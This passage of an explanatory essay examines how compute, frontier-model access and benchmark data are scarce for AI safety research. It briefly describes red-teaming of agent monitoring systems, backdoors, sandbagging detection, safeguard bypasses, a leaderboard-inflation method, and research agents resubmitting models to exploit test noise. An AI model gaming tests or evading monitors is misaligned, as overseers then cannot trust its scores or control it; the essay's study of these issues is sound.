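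All six sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Five said the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his influence, but the sixth said the team had been short from the start. None gave a figure for what the team received. It seems well established that the team got much less than it expected, since Leike's public statement and the anonymous accounts agree.

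It is much less clear how much computing power the team had a right to expect. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the final year. OpenAI later told senators that it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to AI safety, which covers more than one team's work.

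Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023 was 103,000 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had "secured" the same amount in July 2023, each reading gives a different amount for the team, which had about 25 members at the end. The true number secured could be lower than 103,000, because the fleet was still growing in July, or higher, because "secured" may include contracts for later delivery.

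| Reading of the promise | H100-equivalents in use at any time | Per team member |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent in every year | 20,600 | 820 |
| 5 percent a year | 5,150 | 210 |
| 1 percent in the early years | 1,030 | 41 |

Even on the lowest reading, each member would have had about ten times as many chips as a typical academic. A team with that many chips can still run short of computing power if it wants to train models close to the frontier, and Kahn's source said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. In December 2023, the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

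The promise also covered a fixed amount of compute. On the most generous reading, keeping it would have given safety researchers 20,600 H100-equivalents, which would have been 1.2 percent of OpenAI's fleet by the end of 2025. A fixed pledge protects them from cuts but doesn't guarantee them more compute as the company grows.

### What developers have disclosed since

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate their computing power, and included Anthropic's own figures for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development that week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research, in which Claude models do much of the work,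 took about 12 percent.

One week is a short sample, and a single large training run could change the share considerably. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work. It plans to let independent evaluators into the company to monitor such measures, which would help with both problems. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training, so its share of chips does not measure its share of the company's effort. That is true of much safety work, but a company would probably say the same if its safety teams wanted more computing power.

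Comparing Anthropic's 6 percent with OpenAI's 20 percent is mostly misleading, because the 20 percent was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured in 2023, while the 6 percent is a share of research and development computing only. If half of Anthropic's computing went to research and development, its safety work used 3 percent of the total. Three percent of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 36,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 25,000 to 52,000 based on Epoch AI's interval for the fleet. That exceeds the 20,600 that OpenAI's promise would have meant on the most generous reading. Anthropic's fleet was larger by July 2026, so the true amount was probably higher.

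Divided among safety researchers, 36,000 H100-equivalents would be 180 each for 200 people or 90 each for 400. Both headcounts are guesses, because the public list's figure of 40 for Anthropic is almost certainly too low. With any of these headcounts, a safety researcher at Anthropic has far more computing power than one at a university. However, automated agents use part of it, so the amount each person directly controls may be much smaller.

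In August 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training and said that new safety monitoring had added about 20 percent to its computing costs, according to a report by Constantin (2026), *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Monitoring software watches what models do while they work. It makes the company's systems safer, but the chips it uses aren't available for experiments, and if monitoring grows, it could take computing power away from safety researchers. A developer that promised 20 percent of its computing power "for safety" could meet that target with monitoring alone.

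Companies' publications are a poor substitute for disclosure of how much computing power their safety researchers use. *how much of ai labs research is safety* uses a language model to sort the titles of companies' research outputs into safety and other topics. The companies are hard to compare this way because Google DeepMind lists papers in an index, while OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to display on their websites. Titles also don't show how much computing power the work used.

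Some proposals would set a minimum share by rule. Gan describes one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which would reserve computing power for customers and for safety research whose results are open to inspection. Gan asks whether the extra chips for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time but also delays the benefits of better models. In the baseline of Gan's model, starting safety work early with chips taken from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. These figures depend on assumptions about how fast safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. A more robust result is that fixing the share in advance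 does little harm, unless safety research also makes models more capable.

### Applying the growth formula

Growth in output per researcher equals s_K, computing's share of output, times the difference between growth in computing and growth in the number of researchers, so output per researcher falls when researchers grow faster than computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 and research computing to the power 0.45. That gives an s_K of 0.45, close to the 0.44 implied by the summer budget at MATS. The model describes capability research at one company, and nobody has estimated the exponent for safety research.

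The table applies this exponent to four situations over one year, with 21 percent more researchers and with twice as many.

| Situation | Computing | Output per researcher, 21% more researchers | Output per researcher, twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company safety team keeps its share of a fleet that quadruples | ×4 | +71% | +37% |
| A funder's total budget stays constant and chips become 30% more cost-effective | ×1.3 | +3% | −18% |
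| A university keeps the same machines | ×1 | −8% | −27% |
| A funder's total budget stays constant and rental prices rise by 30% | ×0.77 | −18% | −35% |

OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI puts the long-run improvement in chips at 30 percent a year, and rental prices rose 30 percent in early 2026. A higher s_K would make every change in the table larger without reversing any of them. If s_K were 0.71, the share in MATS's winter budget, the university's loss with 21 percent more researchers would be 13 percent instead of 8 percent.

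All of these figures measure calculations. If experiments have to grow as fast as frontier training runs, which grow four- to fivefold a year, the company team's gain of 71 percent, the best result, becomes a loss of 8 to 17 percent, and the university's loss grows from 8 percent to between 51 and 56 percent. In the worst case, with twice as many researchers, higher rental prices and experiments that grow fivefold, output per researcher falls by 68 percent. The employer and the kind of research therefore matter more than exactly how fast the field grows.

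A technical fellow at MATS fares better than the outside researchers in the table, with about 60 percent more output from 2.8 times as many GPU-hours. This followed a single 3.7-fold increase in one programme's budget, which no funder can keep repeating every seven months. But it shows that the losses among researchers outside companies aren't inevitable. If rental prices rise by 30 percent and the field grows by 21 percent, a funder would have to spend 57 percent more in total to keep computing power per researcher constant.

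About 530 of the 620 safety researchers on the 2025 list work outside frontier developers. Even if the list misses several hundred people inside companies, a large part of the field is in the lower three rows of the table. Those rows assume fixed budgets or machines, which public computing programmes could change.

A safety team inside a company has more room for its share of research computing to fall. If the company's fleet quadruples in a year and the team grows by 21 percent, the team's share could fall from 6 to 1.8 percent without any member having less computing power than a year earlier. If the team doubled, the share could fall to 3 percent. Outsiders who saw only the share would think the company had deprived its safety researchers of computing power, although each of them had as much as before.

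## What is scarce about access to frontier models

Model weights are not rival, since two researchers can study separate copies at the same time. Access to frontier models is scarce mainly because developers and governments choose to restrict it. Giving a researcher access also takes up chips, staff time and secure rooms, which can become crowded.

### Exclusion and rivalry

If admitting one more researcher would make others wait longer or get less help, some input to access is rival. If others would lose nothing, the developer is simply excluding that researcher.

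Using chips to answer one person's queries leaves fewer for everyone else, but outside researchers need so few that a chip shortage can't explain why most outsiders never see an unreleased model.

A rate limit caps the number of queries a user may send in a given time. A developer may set one because its servers are full, or to stop people from copying the model's behaviour in bulk. Only the first reason involves rivalry, and a developer could relax such a limit at night. Both kinds of limit restrict what a tester can find. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. Under a hypothetical limit of 500 answers a day, that takes six days. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that rate limits on public services may prevent statistically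 significant results.

The staff needed to support outside access are probably scarcer than chips. According to *Expanding External Access*, the safeguards that make this access secure take time from experienced employees, who may have none to spare. Longer evaluations also need more oversight. Some material is too sensitive to send out. Auditors in other industries read such documents on site, with escorts and personnel checks, so the space available limits how many can work at once.

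The time between finishing a model and releasing it is scarce because each extra day of testing delays revenue and gives competitors time to release first. Teams can test at the same time, so they don't compete with one another for those days. Developers also keep changing the model during this period, so after a month of testing, the released version may differ from the one the testers saw.

Developers exclude people mainly for security and secrecy. An evaluator who learns how to get past a model's filters could leak the method, and one with a version that never refuses could use it for a cyberattack. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

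Secrecy matters because outsiders can infer a lot from small disclosures. For example, the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can be used to work out the size of its internal layers. Evaluators who work with several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This information is non-rival, meaning that a developer can still use it after a competitor learns it. But the developer loses some of its advantage, so companies guard the information as closely as if it were rival.

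### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access* distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access to a model, and treats information about the model separately. The table uses the same categories.

| Access | What a researcher can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or a version without safety training | Obvious dangerous abilities; ways around the safeguards |
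| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities of possible answers and some internal activity, and train the model further on chosen data | How likely a bad answer is; abilities that safety training hides |
| White-box | Also read and change all internal activity, and train towards any objective | Hidden behaviour that no tested query triggers; signs that a model is underperforming on purpose |
| Documents, logs and training data | Read how the company built, tested and deployed the model | What the model may have learned; whether the company does what it claims |

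Black-box tests are limited because nobody can try every input. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers, may go unnoticed unless the tester happens to try that phrase. Grey-box access reduces the number of queries that some tests need. If a dangerous answer is a single word, the tester can read its probability from one query, even if it is one in 1,000, while a black-box tester would need thousands of samples to estimate it. White-box access adds gradients, which show how a small change to the input or to the model's internal activity would affect the answer. Researchers can use them to direct the search towards bad behaviour instead of guessing.

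Auditors can use documents to answer questions that testing cannot settle. If a model fails to explain how to make a toxin, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may show whether it lacked the knowledge or was instructed to refuse. Details of the training data suggest which abilities to look for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists many other sources, including board minutes, incident reports, staff interviews and records of how a company allocates its computing power. With those allocation records, an auditor could directly check declared figures, such as Anthropic's 6 percent for safety work, against logged computing use.

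The kinds of access are mostly complements and poor substitutes for one another, so a developer that provides a lot of one and little of the rest gives evaluators less than it seems to. A backdoor is hard to find by black-box testing even for someone who has read the whole training set, and a team with three days can't make use of a thousand pages of documents. Some substitution is possible, since a team that can see probabilities needs fewer samples and so less time.

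As of January 2026, according to *Expanding External Access*, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model. The evidence that white-box methods find more comes from open-weight models.

### Who gets what

Most safety researchers have the same black-box access to released models as any paying customer. This is true even of newcomers whom a developer supports. Anthropic tells applicants to its safety fellowship that they will mainly use outside infrastructure, such as open-source models and public services.

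Few organisations get access to models before release, and usually only briefly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but in 2025 the safety laboratory Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can run existing tests and simple attacks, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. The UK institute has had deeper access at other times. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given the institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses.

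Such arrangements depend on the developer's goodwill. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic left the British institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, although similar American organisations took part. Only days earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic gave no public reason, and British officials suspected a turn to protectionism. Deliberate exclusion seems likelier than a shortage of staff to support another tester, because the institute was an experienced partner and would have needed less help than most.

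METR has had the widest access of any outside group that has described its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws on a month when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research.

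From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about 15 staff interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's description of what it saw, including measures of each stage of training, the compute used in each area, scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

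Access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other internal data changed what METR, an outside reviewer, could conclude. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

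Readers can check little of this because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could say that the redactions mattered and list the kinds of evidence they covered. Publishing that evidence would have used no GPU time, so it was scarce only because Anthropic withheld it, though for a serious reason. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having on those terms.

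Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion, so the 6 percent figure for July still comes from the company's own count. More money would not have solved this, since METR had just raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR also acknowledged, according to Bot Mutiny, that it might lose access if it criticised redactions. A developer that chooses its own examiners can favour lenient ones, even if it could give every examiner access.

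Confidentiality also limits what evaluators with private access can share with the field. Under the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even their colleagues at METR can't learn from the work until the developer agrees to release it.

### How many testing places before a release

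In Buchanan's theory, a club is at its best size when the crowding added by one more member would outweigh the gain. The same condition applies to teams that test a model before its release. These teams share the developer's support staff, as club members share a facility.

Suppose that three employees support outside testers for 20 business days, which makes 60 staff days. Setting up a team, with contracts, accounts and security checks, takes five of those days. The employees divide the remaining days equally among the teams, and the number of useful findings a team makes equals the square root of the support days it gets after set-up. All these numbers are invented. With n teams, the total number of findings is

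n × √(60/n − 5) = √(60n − 5n²)

| Teams | Support days per team after set-up | Findings per team | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 3.9 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.6 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.2 | 13.4 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 13.2 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 11.6 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total number of findings is highest with six teams. The sixth team makes 2.24 findings and reduces the other five teams' combined findings by 2.05, so the total rises slightly. A seventh would make 1.89 and reduce the others' findings by 2.08, so the total would fall. With twelve teams, the employees spend all their time on set-up and no testing gets done.

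In this example, the best number of teams is the number of staff days divided by twice the set-up time. Doubling the staff raises that number to twelve and doubles the findings to 26.8. Halving the set-up time also raises it to twelve, and produces 19.0 findings with no extra staff. This is a reason to take reforms that shorten set-up seriously. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments run under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and they recommend standard terms. They also want many more qualified auditors, partly so that the system doesn't depend on a few organisations. In the example, more auditors alone would not produce more findings, because the developer's staff time is the limit.

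If the developer allows five business days for testing instead of 20, its three employees have 15 staff days in total, and the best number of teams falls to one or two, with 3.2 findings in all. The short testing periods of 2025 would therefore limit the number of places even at a developer willing to admit anyone.

A developer would probably provide fewer places than is best for the field, because it pays for the staff and bears any delay while much of the benefit goes to the public. It may also worry that each additional team raises the chance of a leak, which the formula ignores. However, the formula also counts every finding as new, even though teams that run similar tests would partly duplicate one another's work.

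Outsiders cannot tell how crowded these places are, because contracts are confidential, some developers do not name their evaluators, and there is no public count of applicants or places. If developers provide more testing for governments, independent teams may find fewer places left, because both kinds of testing need the same employees in the same weeks. After its dispute with the American government in June 2026, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release.

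### How access disappears

That dispute began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and was open to the public. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

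Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export law as the order's probable legal basis. Officials had regularly used private letters like this one to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, but none had been so broad. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

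Access came back in stages. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reports that in late June the Commerce Secretary let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. DW reports that around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

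The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers during the shutdown, which must have freed some chips, but more computing power would not have helped anyone who had lost access. Fable 5 returned 19 days after the order, which is almost a quarter of a 12-week fellowship. The shutdown probably did little damage to research, though, because the order came only days after the launch and, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos 5. A similar order against an older model would do far more harm if many unfinished studies depended on it.

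Developers also end access when they retire old models. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of Codex, its code-writing model, only a few days' notice that it would be retired, but kept it available to researchers after academics protested. Once a model is gone, researchers cannot replicate studies of it. Suppose a study finds that a trick gets past a model's safeguards 12 percent of the time, and a sceptic who tries it on the model's successor gets 3 percent. Without the old model, nobody can tell whether the study was wrong or the safeguards improved. *Expanding External Access* counts lasting access to the same model among the conditions for independent replication, partly because such access makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

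Keeping a retired model available does take chips away from other uses, because the model occupies them as long as it is ready to answer. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone fill ten chips, and running the model requires at least one more. At $2.60 per chip-hour, keeping one copy ready all year costs about $250,000. Loading it for one week in every month would cost less than $60,000. Developers don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so the true cost may be several times higher, but it would still be small for companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing.

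### Ways to widen access

Remedies differ in which kind of scarcity they relieve.

| Remedy | Effect on exclusion | Effect on rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Free credits for researchers | None | Lower cost to the researcher; no extra chips |
| Legal protection for good-faith testing | Less fear of penalties; no new models | None |
| Controlled access to a closed model's internals | Less, for approved teams | More demand for staff and servers |
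| Shared hosting of open-weight models | None for closed models | Fewer chips for the same work |
| Open weights | None left for that model | Researchers need their own chips, but no help from the developer |

Free credits are the easiest form of access to offer. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 of credits for its publicly available models. It reviews applications every three months and may take another four weeks to issue the credits, so someone who just misses a review can wait about four months, which is longer than most fellowships last. The credits expire after a year and cannot be renewed. $1,000 is less than two days of the maximum computing budget that MATS planned to offer technical fellows in the winter of 2027, though a student with no budget can still run a useful small study with it. Credits relieve a shortage of money, but they leave researchers with the same models and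 permissions as any customer.

Those permissions are a problem for anyone who tests safeguards, because their work is to try to make a model break its rules. OpenAI's usage policies still bind researchers in the programme. If the company suspends a researcher's account by mistake, the researcher can appeal through its help centre. Developers are cautious because a careful tester and an attacker may send exactly the same messages.

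Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours, rules under which good-faith researchers would face lower penalties or none. Auditors would have to follow established good practice to qualify, and victims of real harm should still have someone to hold liable. Requiring good practice partly addresses the developers' worry, because an attacker is unlikely to register and report what they find. A safe harbour would use no chips and could encourage many people who now avoid such tests to run them. But it would protect only those who already have access to a model, and it would not have helped with METR's redacted evidence or helped users of Fable 5 in June.

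Controlled access is meant for models that credits and safe harbours don't open to researchers. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets approved researchers inspect the model's internal activity through an interface. *Expanding External Access* argues that developers could already offer grey-box access this way without much risk to security. Stronger protections, such as secure enclaves (sealed computing environments that keep both the model and the tests private), require everyone to be online at once and still struggle with large computations. Controlled access replaces exclusion with rivalry, since researchers must compete for places limited by the developer's supply of employees to support them and servers to run their experiments.

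Shared hosting needs fewer chips because many researchers can use the same loaded copy of a model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, hosts open-weight models on shared GPUs. Researchers elsewhere send it experiments that read or change a model's internal activity, which ordinary paid services do not allow. Suppose 20 groups each need the 400-billion-parameter model for an hour a day. If each group runs its own copy, they need 220 H100s, which sit idle 23 hours a day. Two shared copies need 22 H100s and are busy only 42 percent of the time, so queues stay short. A group with only four GPUs could not otherwise study such a model. The benefit is smaller for researchers who retrain a model, because each needs a separate version.

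Open weights do the most to reduce exclusion. Researchers get white-box access without asking and keep it for as long as they have the file, because neither a model's retirement nor an export order can remove the copies they already have. The developer's support staff are also no longer a bottleneck. Researchers still need chips, and their results are useful for frontier safety only to the extent that findings on open models apply to closed ones. Open weights also don't provide the board minutes and staff interviews that Brundage and colleagues discuss, since weights contain no record of how the company made its decisions.

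Developers object to releasing weights because they can't take them back. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 on the day the government told it to, and it can repair a filter or ban an abusive customer. The developer of an open model can't do any of this to copies that other people hold, and those people can train the safeguards away. Developers also object that competitors get the model for free. This matters less as a model ages, because competitors can learn little from one that is three generations old. Developers could therefore host retired models for replication, or release the weights of those they judge safe, at much lower commercial cost than opening their newest models.

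## What is scarce about research data

Researchers mostly don't crowd one another out of published datasets, because anyone can copy a dataset without taking it from anyone else. More users may even improve a dataset by finding its errors. Yet in a survey by Gelles and colleagues, researchers worried more about data than about computing power. This is partly because test questions lose value with use, and specialists have to write new ones.

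A dataset can lose value as evidence even if anyone can copy it freely. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, showed that error rates can rise when many researchers test hypotheses on the same data. At the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist produce at least one false discovery 64 percent of the time. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25 percent for each of the 20. Each additional study then makes real effects harder to detect in all the others.

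### How a test set wears out

A held-out test set is data that developers keep out of training to measure what a model has learned. The score is reliable as long as nobody has used the test to design the model. Researchers usually break this condition without noticing, by looking at a score, changing something and testing again.

Suppose a researcher builds 20 versions of a safety filter, each of which would stop 80 percent of all harmful requests. On a test of 500 requests, luck moves each score by a point or two. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best score will average about 83 percent. The researcher publishes that version, then a colleague builds 20 variants of it and publishes the one that scores best on the same test. The published score rises again, although the filters are no better than before. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the test, because earlier scores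 guide later attempts.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) shows how far someone could deliberately inflate a test score. The test has yes-or-no items, and the attacker submits random answers. Whenever a submission scores below 50 percent, the attacker reverses all its answers. A majority vote over all the submissions then scores far above 50 percent on the test, though it would do no better than chance on new items. The table gives the approximate score of this vote, calculated from the normal distribution.

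| Random submissions | Score on 1,000 items | Score on 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 51% |
| 100 | 60% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 60% |

When the false gain is small, it is about 0.32 × √(submissions/items). This agrees with Blum and Hardt's (2015) observation in *The Ladder* that the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions. If researchers make twice as many submissions, the test set therefore needs twice as many items to keep the worst-case error constant. In this sense, a test set is a rival input, since each researcher's submissions make it less reliable for everyone who builds on the published scores.

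Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. The worst-case error then hardly depends on the number of submissions, but Zheng proved that the error bound grows with the cube root of the ratio of accounts to items. The proof concerns one entrant with many accounts, but a hundred researchers who read one another's results may come close to that case. The scale also becomes coarser. Zheng estimates that a precision of 10 points takes about 1,000 items and a precision of one point takes a million.

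### The reusable holdout

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) asked how many adaptive checks a dataset of n items can support. A check is any request for an average over the data, such as a model's score. The dataset can support a number of checks exponential in n if researchers fix them all in advance, but adaptive checks, which are chosen based on earlier results, need much more data.

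| Use of the n items | Adaptive checks at a given accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fresh items for every check | Proportional to n |
| Plain reuse of all items | At most proportional to n |
| Reuse with random noise added to every score | About n² |
| Reusable holdout | Exponential in n, if at most about n² checks reveal overfitting |

The last row comes from a follow-up by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Their method puts a program between researchers and the test set:

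1. A researcher develops a model on separate training data and requests a check.
2. The program compares the model's score on the training data with its score on the test set, and adds a little random noise to the comparison.
3. If the scores are close, the program returns the training score, so the researcher learns only that the two agree.
4. If they differ, the program returns the test score with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it answers no more requests.

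Researchers learn almost nothing about particular test items this way, so they have little to overfit to.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on artificial data with 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items. Each item had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could predict labels with more than 50 percent accuracy. A simulated researcher kept the attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a model. With ordinary reuse of the test set, the model scored over 63 percent on it, even though the researcher had used it only once before, to choose the attributes. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50 percent. In another run, where 20 attributes carried information, the researcher could still find a good model with the reusable holdout.

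The formal guarantee is much less useful for tests of ordinary size. Suppose a field wants 1,000 checks, all accurate to within 10 points with 95 percent confidence, and expects fewer than ten to reveal overfitting. With the constants in the 2015 theorem, the test set would need about 17 million items. Using fresh items for every check would require about 530,000 in total, by a standard bound. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings. But in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) found the same problem across this literature and called it a major obstacle to practical adoption. Their own method lets researchers guess an answer and its margin of error, then verifies the guess on reserved data. In their experiments, it did better than splitting the data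 into a fresh portion for each check, even with modest amounts of data.

### Little wear in ordinary practice

Theory describes the damage a determined attacker could do by reusing a test set, but ordinary researchers seem to do much less. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for about a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The newest models lost least, whereas they should have lost most if adaptive reuse had caused the fall, since they came after the most tuning. On CIFAR-10, the best model dropped from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while an old method dropped from 85.6 to 73.1. The ranking of models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder.

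Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided that complication in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by studying 120 contests on the platform Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test while the contest runs, and a hidden part decides the winner. Because most contests split the items at random, a difference between the two scores measures overfitting. Among the best entries, the difference was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions were contests with very small tests, one with only 209 public items, or with splits that weren't random.

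These results are strong evidence that heavy use does not quickly ruin a large test set. They are less reassuring for safety tests, which often have only a few hundred items. Kaggle's contestants also knew that hidden items would decide the prize, so overfitting would have hurt their chances of winning. A laboratory that publishes a score on a public benchmark seldom faces such a check.

AI agents make far more attempts than people, and some deliberately exploit luck. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) offers some reassurance. Research agents do adapt to test feedback, but their successful strategies tend to be simple, and a simple strategy can't encode much about the quirks of particular test items. An easy safeguard is to keep one test that the agents never see, as Chen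 and colleagues did.

A shortage of chips may lead researchers to overuse test data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on test data as common practice. It suggests that researchers do this because current models require so much computing, and that they assume comparing one test-tuned model with another is good enough.

### Test items in training data

A test set can also fail because a model has trained on its items. This problem is separate from adaptive reuse, which, as *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out, occurs even when the test set is hidden and nothing has leaked. Leaks do more damage than adaptive reuse, and recent evidence of them is much stronger.

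*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet had their final training as assistants, on 20 benchmarks. Each model received a few solved examples and one new item, and could keep writing after it had answered. An item counted as leaked only if the model then wrote out the item's complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval (a programming test), 85 percent of OpenBookQA (a science test) and 80 percent of GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Its copy of one HumanEval item included the original's spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1 percent of GSM8K.

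When the study marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved a leaked item anyway. ERNIE correctly answered about 97 percent of the OpenBookQA items it did not reproduce, which made up 14.6 percent of the test. On GSM8K, it correctly answered about 86 percent of the items it did not reproduce, compared with 91 percent of the whole test. Either leaks account for less of ERNIE's score than the adjusted average suggests, or the model had also memorised items that it did not write out, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

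Leaks also affect the final training of AI agents. One task in a test of computer work requires a harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't give the vocal ranges that a hidden grading program checks. When the researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its output included all four ranges. While it was solving tasks, its output included apparent hidden rules on 14 percent of them, compared with 2 percent for its predecessor.

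Safety researchers inherit these problems when they start from an open-weight model. If the model has memorised a test of honesty, a high score is weak evidence that it is honest. A registration page only partly protects a test, because copies spread through code repositories, forums and derived datasets. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even restricted tests can enter training indirectly, for example when a new model learns from the outputs of an older one.

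More researchers probably mean more copies of a test and faster leaks into training data, but the effect is weak. A test can leak from a single public copy if a developer trains on it, so public tests would still leak even if safety research stopped growing.

### The people who write and check the tests

Replacing a worn-out or leaked test takes skilled labour. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a widely used programming test of 500 items that people checked by hand. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken, which suggests that good items are hard to write.

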